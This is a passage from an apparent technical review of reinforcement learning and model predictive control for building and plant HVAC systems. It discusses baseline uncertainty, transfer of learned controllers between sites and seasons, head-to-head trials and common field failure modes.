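The error of only 0.07% in the 46-day total is probably mostly luck, because much larger errors on individual days happened to cancel. With a CV of 8.6%, the Guideline 14 formula gives an uncertainty of about ±3.8% for a 46-day total at 68% confidence. If that is right, an error as small as 0.07% would occur in only one or two of every hundred such tests.

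The same baseline had a bias of +7.85% over a separate 43-day validation period, outside the 5% limit that Ali and colleagues had set for accepting a model. They deployed the model anyway, and they attribute the failure to a change in the hotel, which in December 2025 used 26% more energy than a year earlier at the same peak enthalpy (a measure of the heat and moisture in the outdoor air). If their explanation is right, the model predicted too little energy use, and a controller that truly saved about 8% in those weeks would have appeared to save nothing. If the hotel's energy use had fallen instead, a controller that did nothing could have appeared to save about 8%.

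Measuring for longer does not fix this kind of error, which RMI (2017), an American energy research organisation, calls bias error. Bias error makes the total too high or too low, whereas random error is the scatter of the predictions around the actual values. The Guideline 14 formula covers random error, which shrinks as more days are measured. If a hotel opens a new kitchen in the second month of a trial, the resulting bias remains in every later month.

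Refitting the baseline on newer data helps. When Ali and colleagues extended their records to 607 days, the error in the total over one test period fell from 6.05% to 1.38%. However, the baseline can only be fitted to days when the conventional controller ran the building. Once a learned controller runs a plant permanently, there are no new days to fit, and the baseline becomes less reliable every month. An owner who wants to know whether the saving has lasted would have to return to the old controller from time to time.

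Small claimed savings are therefore hard to believe unless the measurement was unusually good. Khabbazi and colleagues' review includes trials of MPC at Canadian central heating plants, with savings of 1.3–2.8% over 48 to 67 days. If the plants' baselines were as uncertain as the hotel's, a 67-day total would be uncertain by about ±3.2% at 68% confidence, which is more than the largest of these savings. The heating plants may well have steadier demand than a hotel, and so better baselines, but a reader would need the uncertainty figures to judge.

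For savings of around 5%, switching back and forth between controllers gives more convincing evidence than any regression, because a new kitchen or a dirty heat exchanger then affects both controllers about equally. Ali and colleagues plan to alternate controllers from day to day once theirs leaves shadow mode. Errors of this size matter less when savings are 20% or more. For example, the 40% cut in steam at Yokkaichi is too large for ordinary noise to explain, although the main doubt about that result was not noise.

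## Whether a controller that works at one site works at another

At a new plant, developers can reuse either a trained policy or only the method that produced it. Luo and colleagues reused the method at their two sites with Trane, where they trained the neural networks on each plant's own records. A company that can reuse only the method has to pay engineers for each new plant.

A policy can face unfamiliar conditions when it moves to a new site, when it goes from a simulator to a real plant, when it runs through its first summer after training in winter, or when somebody replaces a pump. Most of the field evidence concerns policies that went from a simulator to a plant, and there are only a few cases of the other changes.

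### The work at each new site

To set up their controller at a plant, Luo and colleagues wrote a "facility configuration", which lists the sensors, the available actions, the goal and the limits. Getting the limits right took a lot of time. Facility managers can usually tell when something is wrong, but they had never had to write down every such situation in advance as an inequality. One limit compared a temperature with a formula containing six other values, some measured and some chosen by the manager.

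The limits also sometimes contradicted each other, so the program rejected every candidate action and the engineers had to work out which limits were in conflict. They also noticed that Trane's rules sometimes produced actions that the learned controller's limits forbade, and they relaxed those limits with Trane's help.

The data also needed attention, because some sensors were stuck, gave physically impossible readings or used different units from the limits. The engineers turned the problems they found at the first site into a checklist, which made this work much quicker at the second. Luo and colleagues don't report the hours spent at either site, so it is hard to say how long a third would take. They suggest reducing the engineering at later plants by first training on simulations of many different facilities.

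### From a simulator to a plant

The policies at ENEOS Materials' distillation column, Aramco's gas plant and Meta's data centres all learned in simulators and then ran real equipment. *Building2Building* (Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues, 2026) also cites a 2019 project in which policies trained in a calibrated building simulator ran a real building. These cases are good evidence that policies trained in simulators can run real equipment. But in each case engineers used a simulator made or adjusted for that particular site, so the approach still required work at each site.

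It is harder to find out how much performance a policy loses when it is transferred. *A scalable approach for real-world implementation of deep reinforcement learning controllers* (Coraci, Silvestri and colleagues, 2025) gives some of the clearest numbers, from a 23 m² office in a research building run by Empa in Switzerland. Warm water in the concrete ceiling heats the office, and the controller sets how far the water valve opens every five minutes. After calibration, the simulator predicted room temperature with a typical error of 0.62°C and energy use with an average error of 9.9%.

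In a simulated winter, the policy used 23% and 32% less energy than two rule-based controllers. It then ran the real office for nine days in March 2024. When the researchers simulated the same two controllers in that March weather, the policy's savings were only 10% and 1%, and a simple proportional-integral (PI) loop holding 21°C used about 3% less energy than the policy. The policy kept the temperature closer to its limits than the other controllers did. March was much milder than the training winter, which left less heating to save, so simulator error may explain only part of the drop.

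Some of the policy's choices were poor. One day it left the heating off while the office was occupied and too cold. It also heated the empty office at times, apparently to make up for not heating it the day before.

Researchers sometimes test whether a policy transfers by moving it from one simulator to another. In his doctoral thesis, Brandi trained a policy on a model fitted to data and then ran it, without further learning, on a calibrated physical simulation of an office building. The policy used 18% less energy than a rule-based controller. This kind of test helps check whether a policy has merely exploited quirks of the simulator it trained in, but both simulators may leave out the same things, such as people opening windows.

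### Simulators built from records

A physical simulator's equations specify what effect a valve has. A simulator built from a plant's records is cheaper, but it has to learn that effect from what the old controller did. The problem for Luo and colleagues' early models was setpoints that never moved. Setpoints that did move can be more misleading, because the old controller moved them in response to other conditions, and the simulator can mistake the effects of those conditions for the effects of the setpoints.

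Take an invented hotel room whose temperature changes over five minutes by

change = heat gain − 0.005 × valve opening

where the opening of the chilled-water valve is in per cent and the heat gain is in °C. In the morning the gain is 0.1°C and the old controller opens the valve 20%, so the temperature stays level. In the afternoon, sun and guests raise the gain to 0.5°C. The controller opens the valve to 80%, and the room still warms by 0.1°C.

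Nobody records the heat gain, so a program has only the valve positions and temperatures. In those records, the room warmed when the valve was further open, so the program may predict that opening the valve warms the room. But the extra opening made the room 0.3°C cooler than it would otherwise have been. More records of the same kind would not help, because the old controller never opened the valve wide on a cool morning.

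Ali and colleagues ran into this problem in their hotel project. Their first simulator predicted what would happen next by finding the seven most similar moments in a unit's records and combining the changes that had followed them. For some room units, it reproduced the association between hot rooms and open valves instead of the valve's cooling effect. For most units, the valve had no effect on the simulated room. In one training run, the reward stayed flat for 600,000 steps because the simulator did not respond to the policy's actions.

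The simulated energy use was also wrong. On 26 of the 45 units that Ali and colleagues checked, simulated energy use fell as the valve opened. In the hotel's real records the two rose together, with correlations between 0.65 and 0.97. The lookup did not preserve this relationship, apparently because it copied past energy use without accounting for the valve. A policy trained in such a simulator could learn to "save" energy by opening valves.

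Ali and colleagues fixed this by adding an energy model constrained to have the right sign, which cut the error over six hours to about a sixth of what it had been. They still abandoned the simulator, because each unit needed its own corrections and every measure that made the policy behave well also pulled it back towards actions already in the records, where a simulator adds little.

### Learning every night in a hotel

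The second version of the hotel controller learns directly from recorded transitions, each made up of the sensor readings, the valve command the equipment carried out, the reward, and the next readings. At two o'clock each morning, a small computer in the hotel makes up to 10,000 updates to the networks and scores the resulting policy on days kept out of training. If the new policy passes, it replaces the current one.

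A penalty keeps the new policy close to the one already in use:

penalty = β × ((new opening − current opening) ÷ 10)²

The openings are in percentage points, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A change of 20 points is penalized four times as heavily as a change of 10. Another term keeps the predicted returns close to those in the records. When Ali and colleagues replayed sixty days of data without these safeguards, the policy drifted 49 to 90 points from the incumbent controller's valve positions.

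The description of recorded transitions as a teacher that is always right about cause and effect is too strong, because every record in the hypothetical hotel room was also true. In shadow mode, the BMS issues all the valve commands, so each night adds more examples of what the old controller does. The learned controller will get evidence about other valve positions only when operators let it try them.

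So far, controllers that work at one site haven't worked at another. Since 19 September 2026, a frozen policy from the first version has run in shadow mode on 104 units, at a different hotel from the one where Ali and colleagues tested their energy baseline. Its advice generally followed room temperature in the right direction, with a correlation of 0.55. But its advice jumped between extreme valve positions on a class of fan-coil units (small units that blow room air over a coil) that it had never trained on. The fans were also off in 23% of the readings from such units, while the training records showed the fans as always on.

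Energy results will not be available until a meter is repaired. The second version has also run only in shadow mode, and its live results are not yet public. Because it starts from the frozen policy, it may retain some errors from the abandoned simulator.

### Five levels of evidence

Ali and colleagues are unusually careful about what such tests can show. They distinguish five levels of evidence:

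| Level | Test | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compare controllers in a simulator from the same starting points | How well the policy does in that simulator |
| 2 | Score the policy on recorded days kept out of training | How its choices and predictions relate to the records |
| 3 | Run it in shadow mode | Whether its live advice is sensible |
| 4 | Let it control the equipment in a pilot | What happens to comfort and energy use |
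| 5 | Apply measurement and verification | How large the saving is, and how certain |

At level 1, the first version cut comfort violations on one simulated unit from 57.4% to 42.3% and reduced energy use by about 10%. The researchers rightly treat this as a result about the simulation only, given what they later learned about the simulator.

The level 2 checks measure how far the policy's valve positions are from the BMS's and whether its predicted returns match the recorded ones. They also count how many departures of at least five points go in the physically sensible direction. These checks can catch a dangerous policy but can't identify a better one, because a policy that copied the BMS exactly would score perfectly on distance without saving anything.

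Ali and colleagues conclude from their sixty-day replay that the controller is fit to take control, and that only a pilot could show that it does better than the BMS. The second conclusion is well supported, but the first seems too strong because the replay could not show how the rooms would respond to commands that were never carried out. The Trane trials reached level 4, while most research on transfer between buildings is still at level 1.

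### From one season to another

Brandi, Piscitelli and colleagues (2020), in *Deep reinforcement learning to optimise indoor temperature control and heating energy consumption*, trained a policy to set the temperature of the water sent to the heaters in a simulated office building. They then tested a frozen copy and one that kept learning in four scenarios, with changes in the weather, when people were present and the indoor temperatures required.

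Both the copy that kept learning and the one that didn't saved 5–12% of heating energy compared with a conventional controller, and held the temperature better, when their inputs were well chosen. Only the copy that kept learning did well with poorly chosen inputs. The choice of inputs can therefore matter as much as further training. For example, a policy can follow a new target temperature without further training if it receives the difference between the room temperature and the target, but not if it receives only the room temperature, which doesn't show that the target has changed.

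*ADAPT* (2026) reports a control method that held up substantially better than its rivals in experiments that transferred control between summer and winter, and between the climates of Stockholm and Arizona. It criticises earlier approaches for needing experience in the new conditions and for offering few guarantees when weather or indoor heat goes beyond the training data.

The ENEOS controller and the Nashville trial in Khabbazi and colleagues' review suggest that a controller can keep working in the field for a year. But engineers revised the ENEOS controller during its run, so it doesn't show whether an unchanged policy would have kept working that long. The Trane trials were too short to test whether a controller can last a year.

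Equipment can change modes with the season. On 13 and 14 April 2024, during a second trial at Empa, warm weather made the heating system switch to cooling and send cold water through pipes that normally carried warm water. Opening the valve in a chilly room would then have made it colder. The researchers left these two days out of the analysis, which is reasonable for a heating trial, but a controller in ordinary use would have to handle the switch every year. Luo and colleagues planned for a similar switch in chiller plants, some of which can cool water with outside air in cold weather, without running the compressors. Their controller always produced settings for both modes, and the plant used only those for the current mode.

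Continual learning may also help. The hotel project includes a separate program that predicts temperatures five minutes ahead and updates itself after every reading. Over eighteen months of replayed records, its average error was between 0.16 and 0.45°C, depending on the type of unit, and nobody had to retrain it. But temperatures usually change little in five minutes, so predicting no change might be about as accurate. Ali and colleagues do not report that comparison.

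### From one building to another

In the second trial at Empa, Coraci, Silvestri and colleagues tested transfer by copying the trained policy from the first office to another on the same floor and running it there from 3 to 26 April 2024. To their knowledge, this was the first such transfer of an RL controller in real buildings.

The second office had a warmer target range, 23–25°C instead of 21–23°C. The policy could still be used because its inputs included the distance from the room temperature to each limit, and these distances were the same at 24°C in the second office as at 22°C in the first. The researchers also trained it on two weeks of records from the second office's rule-based controller, then continued training it once a day. They halved the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, so that new data would not quickly erase what the policy had learned in the first office.

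| Controller in the second office | Energy per day | Average size of a temperature violation |
|---|---|---|
| Transferred RL policy | 2.81 kWh | 0.247°C |
| PI loop at 23°C | 2.98 kWh | 0.385°C |
| Refined rules | 3.35 kWh | 0.415°C |
| Existing rules | 3.55 kWh | 0.371°C |
| PI loop at 23.5°C | 3.67 kWh | 0.347°C |
| RL without earlier training | 3.94 kWh | 0.572°C |
| PI loop at 24°C | 4.78 kWh | 0.453°C |

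The comparison with untrained RL is the most relevant to transfer. The copied policy used 29% less energy and had smaller violations, so its training in the first office probably helped. The researchers' headline saving of up to 40% is less impressive because the PI loop used for comparison held the room a degree above the lower limit. Against the best PI loop, the saving was 6%.

All seven results come from the simulator. Only the transferred policy ran in the real office, and the researchers then simulated the effect of its valve positions. The simulator's energy predictions were off by 9.6% on average during the main part of the trial, which is more than the gap between the policy and the best PI loop. The simulator's temperature error was 0.92°C, several times the differences in the last column. That column also gives only the average size of the violations, not how often they happened.

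Even if the results are right, this was an easy transfer. The two offices are in the same building, are almost the same size and have the same kind of heated ceiling, though only one has an adaptive solar façade. A chiller plant in another city would differ in far more ways.

*Online transfer learning strategy for enhancing the scalability and deployment* (Coraci, Brandi and colleagues, 2023) reported an earlier trial of a similar approach between simulated buildings. Electricity costs fell by 20–40%, and temperature violations were about half those under a rule-based controller. The transferred policy did slightly worse than one trained in advance for the target building, but an owner might well accept that because the transferred policy needed no model of the building.

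### One controller for buildings it has never seen

Some researchers want a single controller that can run almost any building. They often call it a foundation model, meaning a model trained on varied data for reuse on many tasks. This is difficult partly because an ordinary neural network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, but the number needed varies from building to building. Among the 6,000 simulated buildings that Taboga and colleagues generated, a house has 2 values to control and a medium-sized office has 36.

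In their first experiment, they avoided this difficulty by using only single-zone houses. They trained a separate policy for each of 100 test houses, and two shared policies on other houses. One shared policy also received facts about the house, such as floor area and year of construction. The separate policies clearly performed best, and the extra facts narrowed the gap. Both shared policies held the temperature well in most houses but failed in a few. These failures matter more than the average to anyone deciding whether to use a shared policy in a particular house, because nobody would know in advance whether it would fail there.

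In the second experiment, one policy learned to control shops, restaurants and two types of office. The program represented each building as a set of parts, such as rooms and fans, and used one small network for each type of part. A transformer, a neural network that can handle any number of parts, then related the parts to one another and helped produce a command for each. The policy could run 20 buildings it hadn't been trained on, and on some of them it did better than a conventional controller based on published high-performance rules.

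Neither experiment shows whether the policies save energy. In both, the reward measured only how closely the temperature followed its target, so a policy could have scored well while wasting energy.

Goldfeder, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *The Smart Buildings Challenge*, set up a public competition on the same problem, because in their view most controllers work well only in the building they were developed for. Entrants can train on six simulated buildings in five climates. The organisers then test each entry on six other buildings in five other climates, for 30 days each. The reward at each step is

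r = 0.6 × comfort − 0.2 × energy cost − 0.2 × carbon

where comfort is zero when every occupied room is within its range and negative otherwise. None of the organisers' four hand-written controllers was best in every training scenario, so even simple rules don't transfer perfectly. The test buildings come from the same generator as the training buildings and vary within the same ranges, which makes them less foreign than a real building would be. Trials at four real sites are due to follow the final deadline of 15 January 2027.

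A controller may not need earlier training to work well in a new building. *Online Identification Can Replace a Floor-Plan Prior on Unseen Buildings* (2026) describes a controller that starts with a simple model of each room, calculated from the building's layout, and corrects it as readings arrive. A planner then uses the models to choose commands, much as in model predictive control. The controller beat a PID controller and two controllers based on ASHRAE's Guideline 36, a set of published control sequences, in every simulated building tested.

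The controller's lead over the tuned Guideline 36 controller came partly from the scoring. The comfort term counts only occupied rooms, so a controller can let an empty building get very cold without a comfort penalty. When both controllers had to aim for at least 5°C, the lead fell to 1.4% on a set of harder buildings. That set also revealed a tuning error that had not shown up on the ordinary validation buildings, so a controller that passes on one set of unseen buildings may still fail on another.

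Another option is to share the model between sites and leave control to MPC. *Very Exciting* (2026) trains general models on simulated buildings in which the controls vary deliberately, and uses them in other buildings without retraining. This avoids the problem with records from a fixed-rule controller, because the training data show the effect of changing a setting independently of conditions in the building. The tests cover only simulated single-zone homes in Central Europe during heating. The paper also notes that further training on the target building doesn't always make such a model more accurate, so it may not fix a poor match.

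Studies of this kind often use the term "zero-shot", which has two opposite meanings. In *Very Exciting*, it describes a model that has already had a lot of training and needs no more in the new building. In a chapter on buildings in the thesis *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it describes a controller that starts with no earlier data and learns everything on site. According to the thesis, heating and cooling may be simple enough for this approach, but most real-world tasks are probably too complex for it to be safe.

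### After the plant changes

A policy can also become outdated without being transferred to another site. At one point in the Trane trials, a sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the sensor in the shared water pipe, where the limit was 45°F. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which produced water at 45°F in the pipe. This saved energy but depended on the sensor error. If a technician had corrected the chiller's sensor, the same setpoint would have produced water at 47°F, two degrees over the limit.

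Luo and colleagues retrained their networks every day, but the networks would still adapt to a repair only gradually. A month of operation gives about 10,000 examples and one day adds about 300, so on the first day after a repair, only 3% of the data would describe the repaired plant. The networks might adapt sooner if they could infer the offset from the difference between the two sensors' readings. Otherwise, engineers would have to notice the change and discard or correct the older data. The software that passed the controller's actions to the equipment also changed several times during the trials.

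Deliberate tests of how a controller handles changes at its own site are hard to find. At Yokkaichi, accounts conflict over whether the same ENEOS controller ran before and after a shutdown. Taboga and colleagues' benchmark includes a task in which the building stays the same but the controllable equipment changes, such as when an office controller with 33 outputs gains three more, but their main transfer experiments cover other tasks. An owner could run a modest version of this test during planned maintenance by keeping a frozen copy of the policy in shadow mode and comparing its advice with that of the retrained policy. A large difference would show that the change had affected what the controller had to learn, though not which policy saves more.

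## Whether reinforcement learning beats the alternatives

The size of a reported saving can depend more on what a controller replaces than on the controller itself. Suppose an invented plant draws 79 kW on average under RL:

| Compared with | Average power | Saving from RL |
|---|---|---|
| Operators moving valves by hand | 100 kW | 21% |
| Rules with fixed setpoints | 90 kW | 12% |
| The same rules after retuning | 82 kW | 4% |
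| MPC | 78 kW | −1% |

RL performs identically in all four rows. The 40% at ENEOS Materials belongs in the first row, because operators had been adjusting the valves by hand. The 9% and 13% in the Trane trials belong in the third row, because the project had retuned the rules. Since these percentages have different baselines, they can't be used to tell which controller is better.

### Easy and hard comparisons

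*Optimal Control of a Data Center Chilled Water Plant with Deep Q-Network* (Zhang, Lin and Yang, 2025) compared RL with rules and MPC on a simulated plant built from a real data centre's records. Each controller set the speeds of the condenser-water pumps and tower fans for a month. RL saved 15.4% and MPC 15.9% compared with a conventional controller that ran everything at full speed (50 Hz). Slowing a fan to 40 Hz cuts its power by about half. Almost any rule that slowed the fans in cool weather would have saved something, so much of the 15% probably reflects the inefficiency of running at full speed.

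The learned policy was also simple enough to replace with a rule. It used only two readings, the outdoor wet-bulb temperature and the load, and its actions affected neither. The discount factor γ was 0.01, so rewards in later hours had almost no effect on the policy. In effect, it was a table with a pump speed and a fan speed for each combination of weather and load, which an engineer could copy into the BMS.

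The near-tie with MPC is weaker evidence than it looks. Zhang and colleagues scored RL on the same month of data it had trained on, after 119 passes, or about ten years of simulated operation. MPC apparently planned with the same plant model that produced the scores. Neither method was tested with an inaccurate plant model, which is the main difficulty in practice.

In *Designing reinforcement learning algorithms for building HVAC control*, Guo, Ham and colleagues (2025) compared RL with fixed rules on real equipment in a 60 m² test room at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, furnished as an office with heated mannequins in place of staff. They ran the rules for 22 days and RL for nine. During working hours, the rules kept the outdoor-air damper 20% open and the chilled water at 6.7°C. The RL controller could also open the damper fully or raise the water to 10°C. On mild days, it used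 16.8% less energy than the rules, largely by cooling the room with outdoor air.

Many buildings already have a rule, called an economiser, that opens the damper when the outdoor air is cool enough. RL might have saved very little compared with such a rule. On hot days, when outdoor air couldn't help with cooling, RL had almost no advantage even over the fixed settings, though only two of the nine days were hot.

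MPC trials have the same problem. Pritoni, Kim and colleagues, in *Prime Time for Model-Predictive Control*, report that four MPC projects in California cut the energy costs of the equipment they controlled by 10–70%, using hypothetical electricity prices that changed during the day. One of the largest savings, 50–60%, came from an office building of about 5,600 m². The old controls there cooled air and then reheated it to keep a minority of offices comfortable, and much of the saving came from doing less of this. A university campus saved about 10% compared with manual operation. These results are good evidence that MPC works in real buildings, but they can't show whether it works better than RL.

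Silvestri, Coraci and colleagues (2024), in *Real building implementation of a deep reinforcement learning controller*, found that RL used 29% more energy than an ideal MPC in simulation. They then ran RL in a real building for two months, where it controlled the temperature 68% better than the best set of rules and used no more energy.

The two results are compatible. An ideal MPC typically has a perfect model and perfect forecasts, so its result shows roughly how much improvement is still possible. A real MPC would lose some of that 29% advantage to errors in its model and weather forecasts. The simulation can't show how much, so an owner choosing between the methods needs a trial of both in the same building.

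### One house, two controllers

Mulayim and colleagues ran such a trial in an occupied 208 m² house from the 1920s in West Lafayette, Indiana. The house uses a heat pump with electric resistance heaters as backup. The backup heaters use far more electricity for the same heat, so a good controller avoids them.

MPC and RL each ran the heating for about a month. Every hour, each program planned the next 24 hours of heating and sent the thermostat a setpoint, rounded to the nearest half degree. Both aimed for 20°C by day and 18°C from midnight to 6 a.m. The baseline was an ordinary thermostat with a constant setpoint of 21°C.

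The weather differed between the test periods, so Mulayim and colleagues fitted a curve for each controller:

E = (a + b × T_out) ÷ COP

Here E is the day's electricity use for heating, and T_out is the mean outdoor temperature. COP, the coefficient of performance, is the heat the pump delivers per unit of electricity, and it falls in cold weather. The constants a and b are estimated from the data. The saving is the gap between two curves over a range of outdoor temperatures in which all the controllers had operated.

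A second calculation replaces T_out with the difference between outdoor and indoor temperature, so a controller gets no credit for simply keeping the house cooler.

| | MPC | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Saving against the constant setpoint | 18.1% | 20.9% |
| 95% interval for that saving | 4.4–30.9% | 2.6–38.3% |
| Saving adjusted for indoor temperature | 11.3% | 8.0% |
| Control work at each new house | about 5 days | about 2 days |

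Both intervals lie above zero, so the trial is evidence that each controller used less energy than the constant setpoint, but it can't rank them. RL's estimate is 2.8 percentage points higher, but the uncertainty is about ±13 points for MPC and ±18 for RL. If the two errors were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −19 to +25 points. The controllers share a baseline, so some of the error cancels and the true interval is probably narrower. Even so, a month with each controller is far too short to detect a gap of 3 points.

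MPC saves more than RL in the adjusted figures, and the first version of the paper concluded that MPC performed better once comfort was taken into account. In that version, the adjusted savings were 12.7% for MPC and 7.3% for RL. In the latest version, the gap has shrunk from 5.4 points to 3.3 and is not statistically significant (p = 0.251). If the controllers were equally efficient, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in four. The 95% interval for RL's unadjusted saving is also more than twice as wide as in the first version, which gave 14–30%.

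Adjusting for the cooler house removes about 7 of MPC's 18 points and 13 of RL's 21, so the baseline accounted for much of the apparent gain. An ordinary programmable thermostat can follow a schedule of 20°C by day and 18°C at night, so a fairer baseline would have used that schedule too.

Another weakness is that the MPC and baseline data come from the winter of 2022–23, while RL ran in January and February 2025. The curves correct for outdoor temperature but not for changes in the house or in how people used it.

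The occupants reported discomfort three times under RL. The first report came on the second day, when the program was still adjusting its balance between energy and comfort and had chosen low setpoints. On the other two occasions the house was at 18°C, the temperature set in the occupants' own night-time schedule, so the discomfort may have been due more to the schedule than to the learning.

The setup gave MPC some advantage on comfort, because MPC reset its discomfort penalty every 12 hours to keep the predicted share of dissatisfied people below 10%. RL used a fixed penalty of $3 per degree-hour away from the target, because its design made the same adjustment impractical.

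### The value of three days' work

RL's clearest advantage in the house was in labour. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that tuning MPC for another house would take about five engineer-days, mostly to fit the model by hand, while RL would take about two because a program does the fitting. Either controller would also need about four days of sensor work, bringing the totals to roughly nine and six. The estimates are for finished software and a house that already has a month of records. Pergantis and colleagues had estimated the repeat work for the same MPC system at 40 days.

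The difference in labour between MPC and RL depends on how well the MPC has to perform. The team later reused its MPC code for cooling in the same house, spending only two days on it and doing no manual tuning. The model was too inaccurate to match the savings from the winter trial. An owner who accepts a less accurate model can therefore have MPC for about the same labour as RL.

Maintenance could also reverse the advantage. Failures in outside software or measurements interrupted RL five times. Each took half a day to two days to resolve, for a total of 2.5 to 10 days. Some of these failures would also have stopped MPC, but RL was more sensitive because it learned from the data every night. A command that never reached the thermostat could cause it to learn something false.

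Neither MPC nor RL makes financial sense in a single house yet, because a day of an engineer's time can cost more than $1,000, which Mulayim and colleagues equate with several years of energy savings in a typical home. In a large plant with a $400,000 annual energy bill, a gap of 3 percentage points in savings between controllers would be worth $12,000 a year, enough to pay for some extra tuning. None of the trials in working chiller plants or chemical plants described so far ran MPC and RL on the same equipment, so they can't show whether such a gap exists there.

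### A commercial test bed

Mulayim and colleagues summarise the closest commercial counterpart, a test-bed comparison in which a predictive controller that learned its models from data cut energy use by over 50% and an RL controller cut it by 48%. The comparison appears to come from *Long-term experimental evaluation and comparison of advanced controls for HVAC systems* (2024), which set out to test several methods on equal terms because earlier simulation studies had reached inconsistent results.

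A gap of about 2 points is again too small to support a firm conclusion without an uncertainty range. The savings are more than three times the 15% average energy saving in the reliable commercial trials that Khabbazi and colleagues reviewed. This may be because the old controller was wasteful or because the tests covered only a small space.

The predictive controller needed the most computing power while running, because it had to solve a planning problem at every step, while RL needed the most for training beforehand. Failures in either often came from communication faults and had little to do with the algorithms.

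In the direct comparisons, RL and MPC mostly differ by a few points, and which one does better depends on how the difference is calculated. The exception is the ideal MPC, which differs by much more but which no owner can install. The choice between RL and MPC therefore has to rest on something other than measured energy, such as labour or the ease of making changes.

Pritoni and colleagues' office building is an example of the second. During the 2024 wildfires, staff closed the outdoor-air dampers to keep smoke out, and the researchers quickly added a "smoke mode" so that the MPC would plan without fresh air. An engineer can make such a change to an MPC by editing a limit or an equation, whereas an RL policy without an explicit model might need retraining on conditions that its records don't contain.

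### Where MPC ends and RL begins

The two controllers in Indiana had more in common than their names suggest. Both described the house with the same equation:

C × dT/dt = (T_m − T) ÷ R_m + (T_out − T) ÷ R_out + Q_heating + Q_other

The left side is the rate at which the house stores heat. C is the heat needed to warm it by one degree, and T is the indoor temperature. The first two terms on the right are heat flowing from the walls and furniture, at temperature T_m, and from outdoors. R_m and R_out measure how strongly the house resists those flows. Q_heating is heat from the heating system, and Q_other is heat from sunshine, people and appliances. Both programs used this equation to predict temperatures and plan ahead, as MPC normally does.

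The methods obtained their values differently. For MPC, the researchers set T_m to the average indoor temperature, estimated R_out from steady nights, and searched for the best combination of R_m and C. They trained a separate model to predict Q_other. The values then stayed fixed.

The RL program fitted all its parameters together, using a month of records, until its plans reproduced both what the old thermostat had done and how the house had responded. Every midnight after that, it made one adjustment to reduce the errors in its temperature predictions and another to the weights on comfort and energy in its planning formula, to increase the predicted reward.

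The technique behind this is called differentiable MPC. A program calculates how the planned action would change if one of the model's numbers changed slightly, then uses the result to improve that number, much as it would train a neural network. Pritoni and colleagues list it as a type of MPC, while Mulayim and colleagues call their controller RL, so a clear win in Indiana could have been counted as a success for either method.

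A hybrid of this kind keeps MPC's ability to plan ahead and its strict limits on actions, such as the heat pump's maximum power. It also keeps parameters with a physical meaning, which proved useful in Indiana. After some nights of learning, the parameter for solar heating became negative, which would mean that sunshine cooled the house. An engineer can spot that mistake at a glance, whereas the same mistake inside an ordinary neural network would be hard to find.

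The hybrid takes automatic fitting and continued learning from RL. The Indiana controller learned to avoid the backup heaters and use the heat pump freely, although its reward priced electricity the same for both. It seems to have learned this partly from the old thermostat's records, in which the backup heaters seldom ran. But those records also limited the controller, because the thermostat had held a steady temperature. The MPC team had used records in which the setpoint dropped and rose again, and obtained a more accurate model.

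Other hybrids use RL only to retune a PID loop. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues cite work on a chemical reactor with changing behaviour, where a conventional PID controller missed its target concentration and RL reached it quickly. Again, nobody had retuned the conventional controller, so the result is stronger evidence for retuning than for RL.

Pritoni and colleagues, who develop MPC, argue that preparing a simulator or enough records for RL can take as much effort as building an MPC model. That may be true of projects such as ENEOS Materials', but it applies less well to the Indiana case, where RL needed only a month of ordinary data and no simulator.

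The same group reports that designing MPC took weeks to months in its projects and tuning took further weeks. Keeping the system running required what the group calls a "PhD-in-the-loop". A method that automates even part of the fitting therefore looks attractive, whether or not it is called reinforcement learning.

Who runs the comparison also matters. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues quote Arroyo and colleagues' observation that researchers tend to pick the method they know and stress the weaknesses of the other. A team will usually tune its preferred method more carefully, which can easily produce a gap of a few points. The Indiana trial reduced this problem somewhat, because two third-year doctoral students developed one controller each, and neither had put an advanced controller into a real building before.

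### Language models as controllers

A newer alternative is to have a large language model choose the settings. Pritoni and colleagues mention two research systems. One, from 2024, uses a model that processes both images and text to adjust an office's heating and cooling. The other, from 2025, looks up technical knowledge about buildings before deciding.

Some researchers consider controllers based on language models to be at an early stage, because the models respond slowly, may cost a lot to run and sometimes produce false information, and there is no robust way to verify their commands. Speed and cost may matter less for supervisory control, where a decision every five or fifteen minutes is often enough, and newer models may make fewer errors. Verification is a more serious problem, because a separate program would have to check each command.

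Pritoni and colleagues think language models would be better used to set up MPC. A model could match a building's sensor names to the right equipment and assemble the planning problem from tested templates, while conventional software would still choose the setpoints. If this works, it would remove much of the manual labour MPC now requires, and with it RL's clearest advantage in Indiana.

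## How learned controllers fail and how plants limit the damage

Many documented failures began outside the learning algorithm, in a sensor, a network link or a badly written limit. Others came from the learning itself, because a controller can perform poorly at first or score well without doing what the owner wanted. The cause matters because each safeguard stops only some kinds of failure.

### Bad readings and conflicting limits

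Luo and colleagues had found sensor faults in the plants' records, and similar faults recurred during live control in the Trane trials. The program could fill a short gap in the readings with a recent value. A stuck sensor is harder to detect because it keeps sending readings, which may be plausible. Engineers found some of the live faults only by watching the controller closely, or after the plant had gone back to its old rules.

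Conventional controllers also act on bad readings, but a controller that keeps learning can learn errors that remain after the fault ends. Ali and colleagues protect the hotel's temperature-forecasting program by clipping readings to a plausible range and capping how much one reading can change the network's weights. In a replay of past data, three one-step jumps of 3.3–5.1°C disturbed the forecasts, which settled again within nine steps, or 45 minutes. These checks work well against sudden errors, but a sensor that drifts by a tenth of a degree a week would stay inside the plausible range, and the program would learn the drift as if the room had changed.

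Conflicting limits, like those in the Trane trials, are easy to set by mistake. For example, one limit might require at least 3,000 gallons a minute of condenser water whenever two chillers run, while another allows at most 2,500 when only one cooling tower is on. Each is sensible alone, but if a facility manager fixes the plant at two chillers and one tower, no flow satisfies both. When limits conflicted in the trials, the program produced no action and the plant returned automatically to Trane's rules, so the main effect was probably some lost savings.

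### Lost communication

A learned controller usually reads sensors and sends commands through an application programming interface (API), a software link to somebody else's system. According to *Long-term experimental evaluation and comparison of advanced controls for HVAC systems*, problems with this link caused most of the control failures during more than five months of tests in a real building. All the controllers still kept indoor conditions acceptable overall, so the failures seem to have done little harm.

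In the Indiana house, interruptions to RL totaled about seven days in a month-long trial. The thermostat could keep working without the program, which limited the harm there too.

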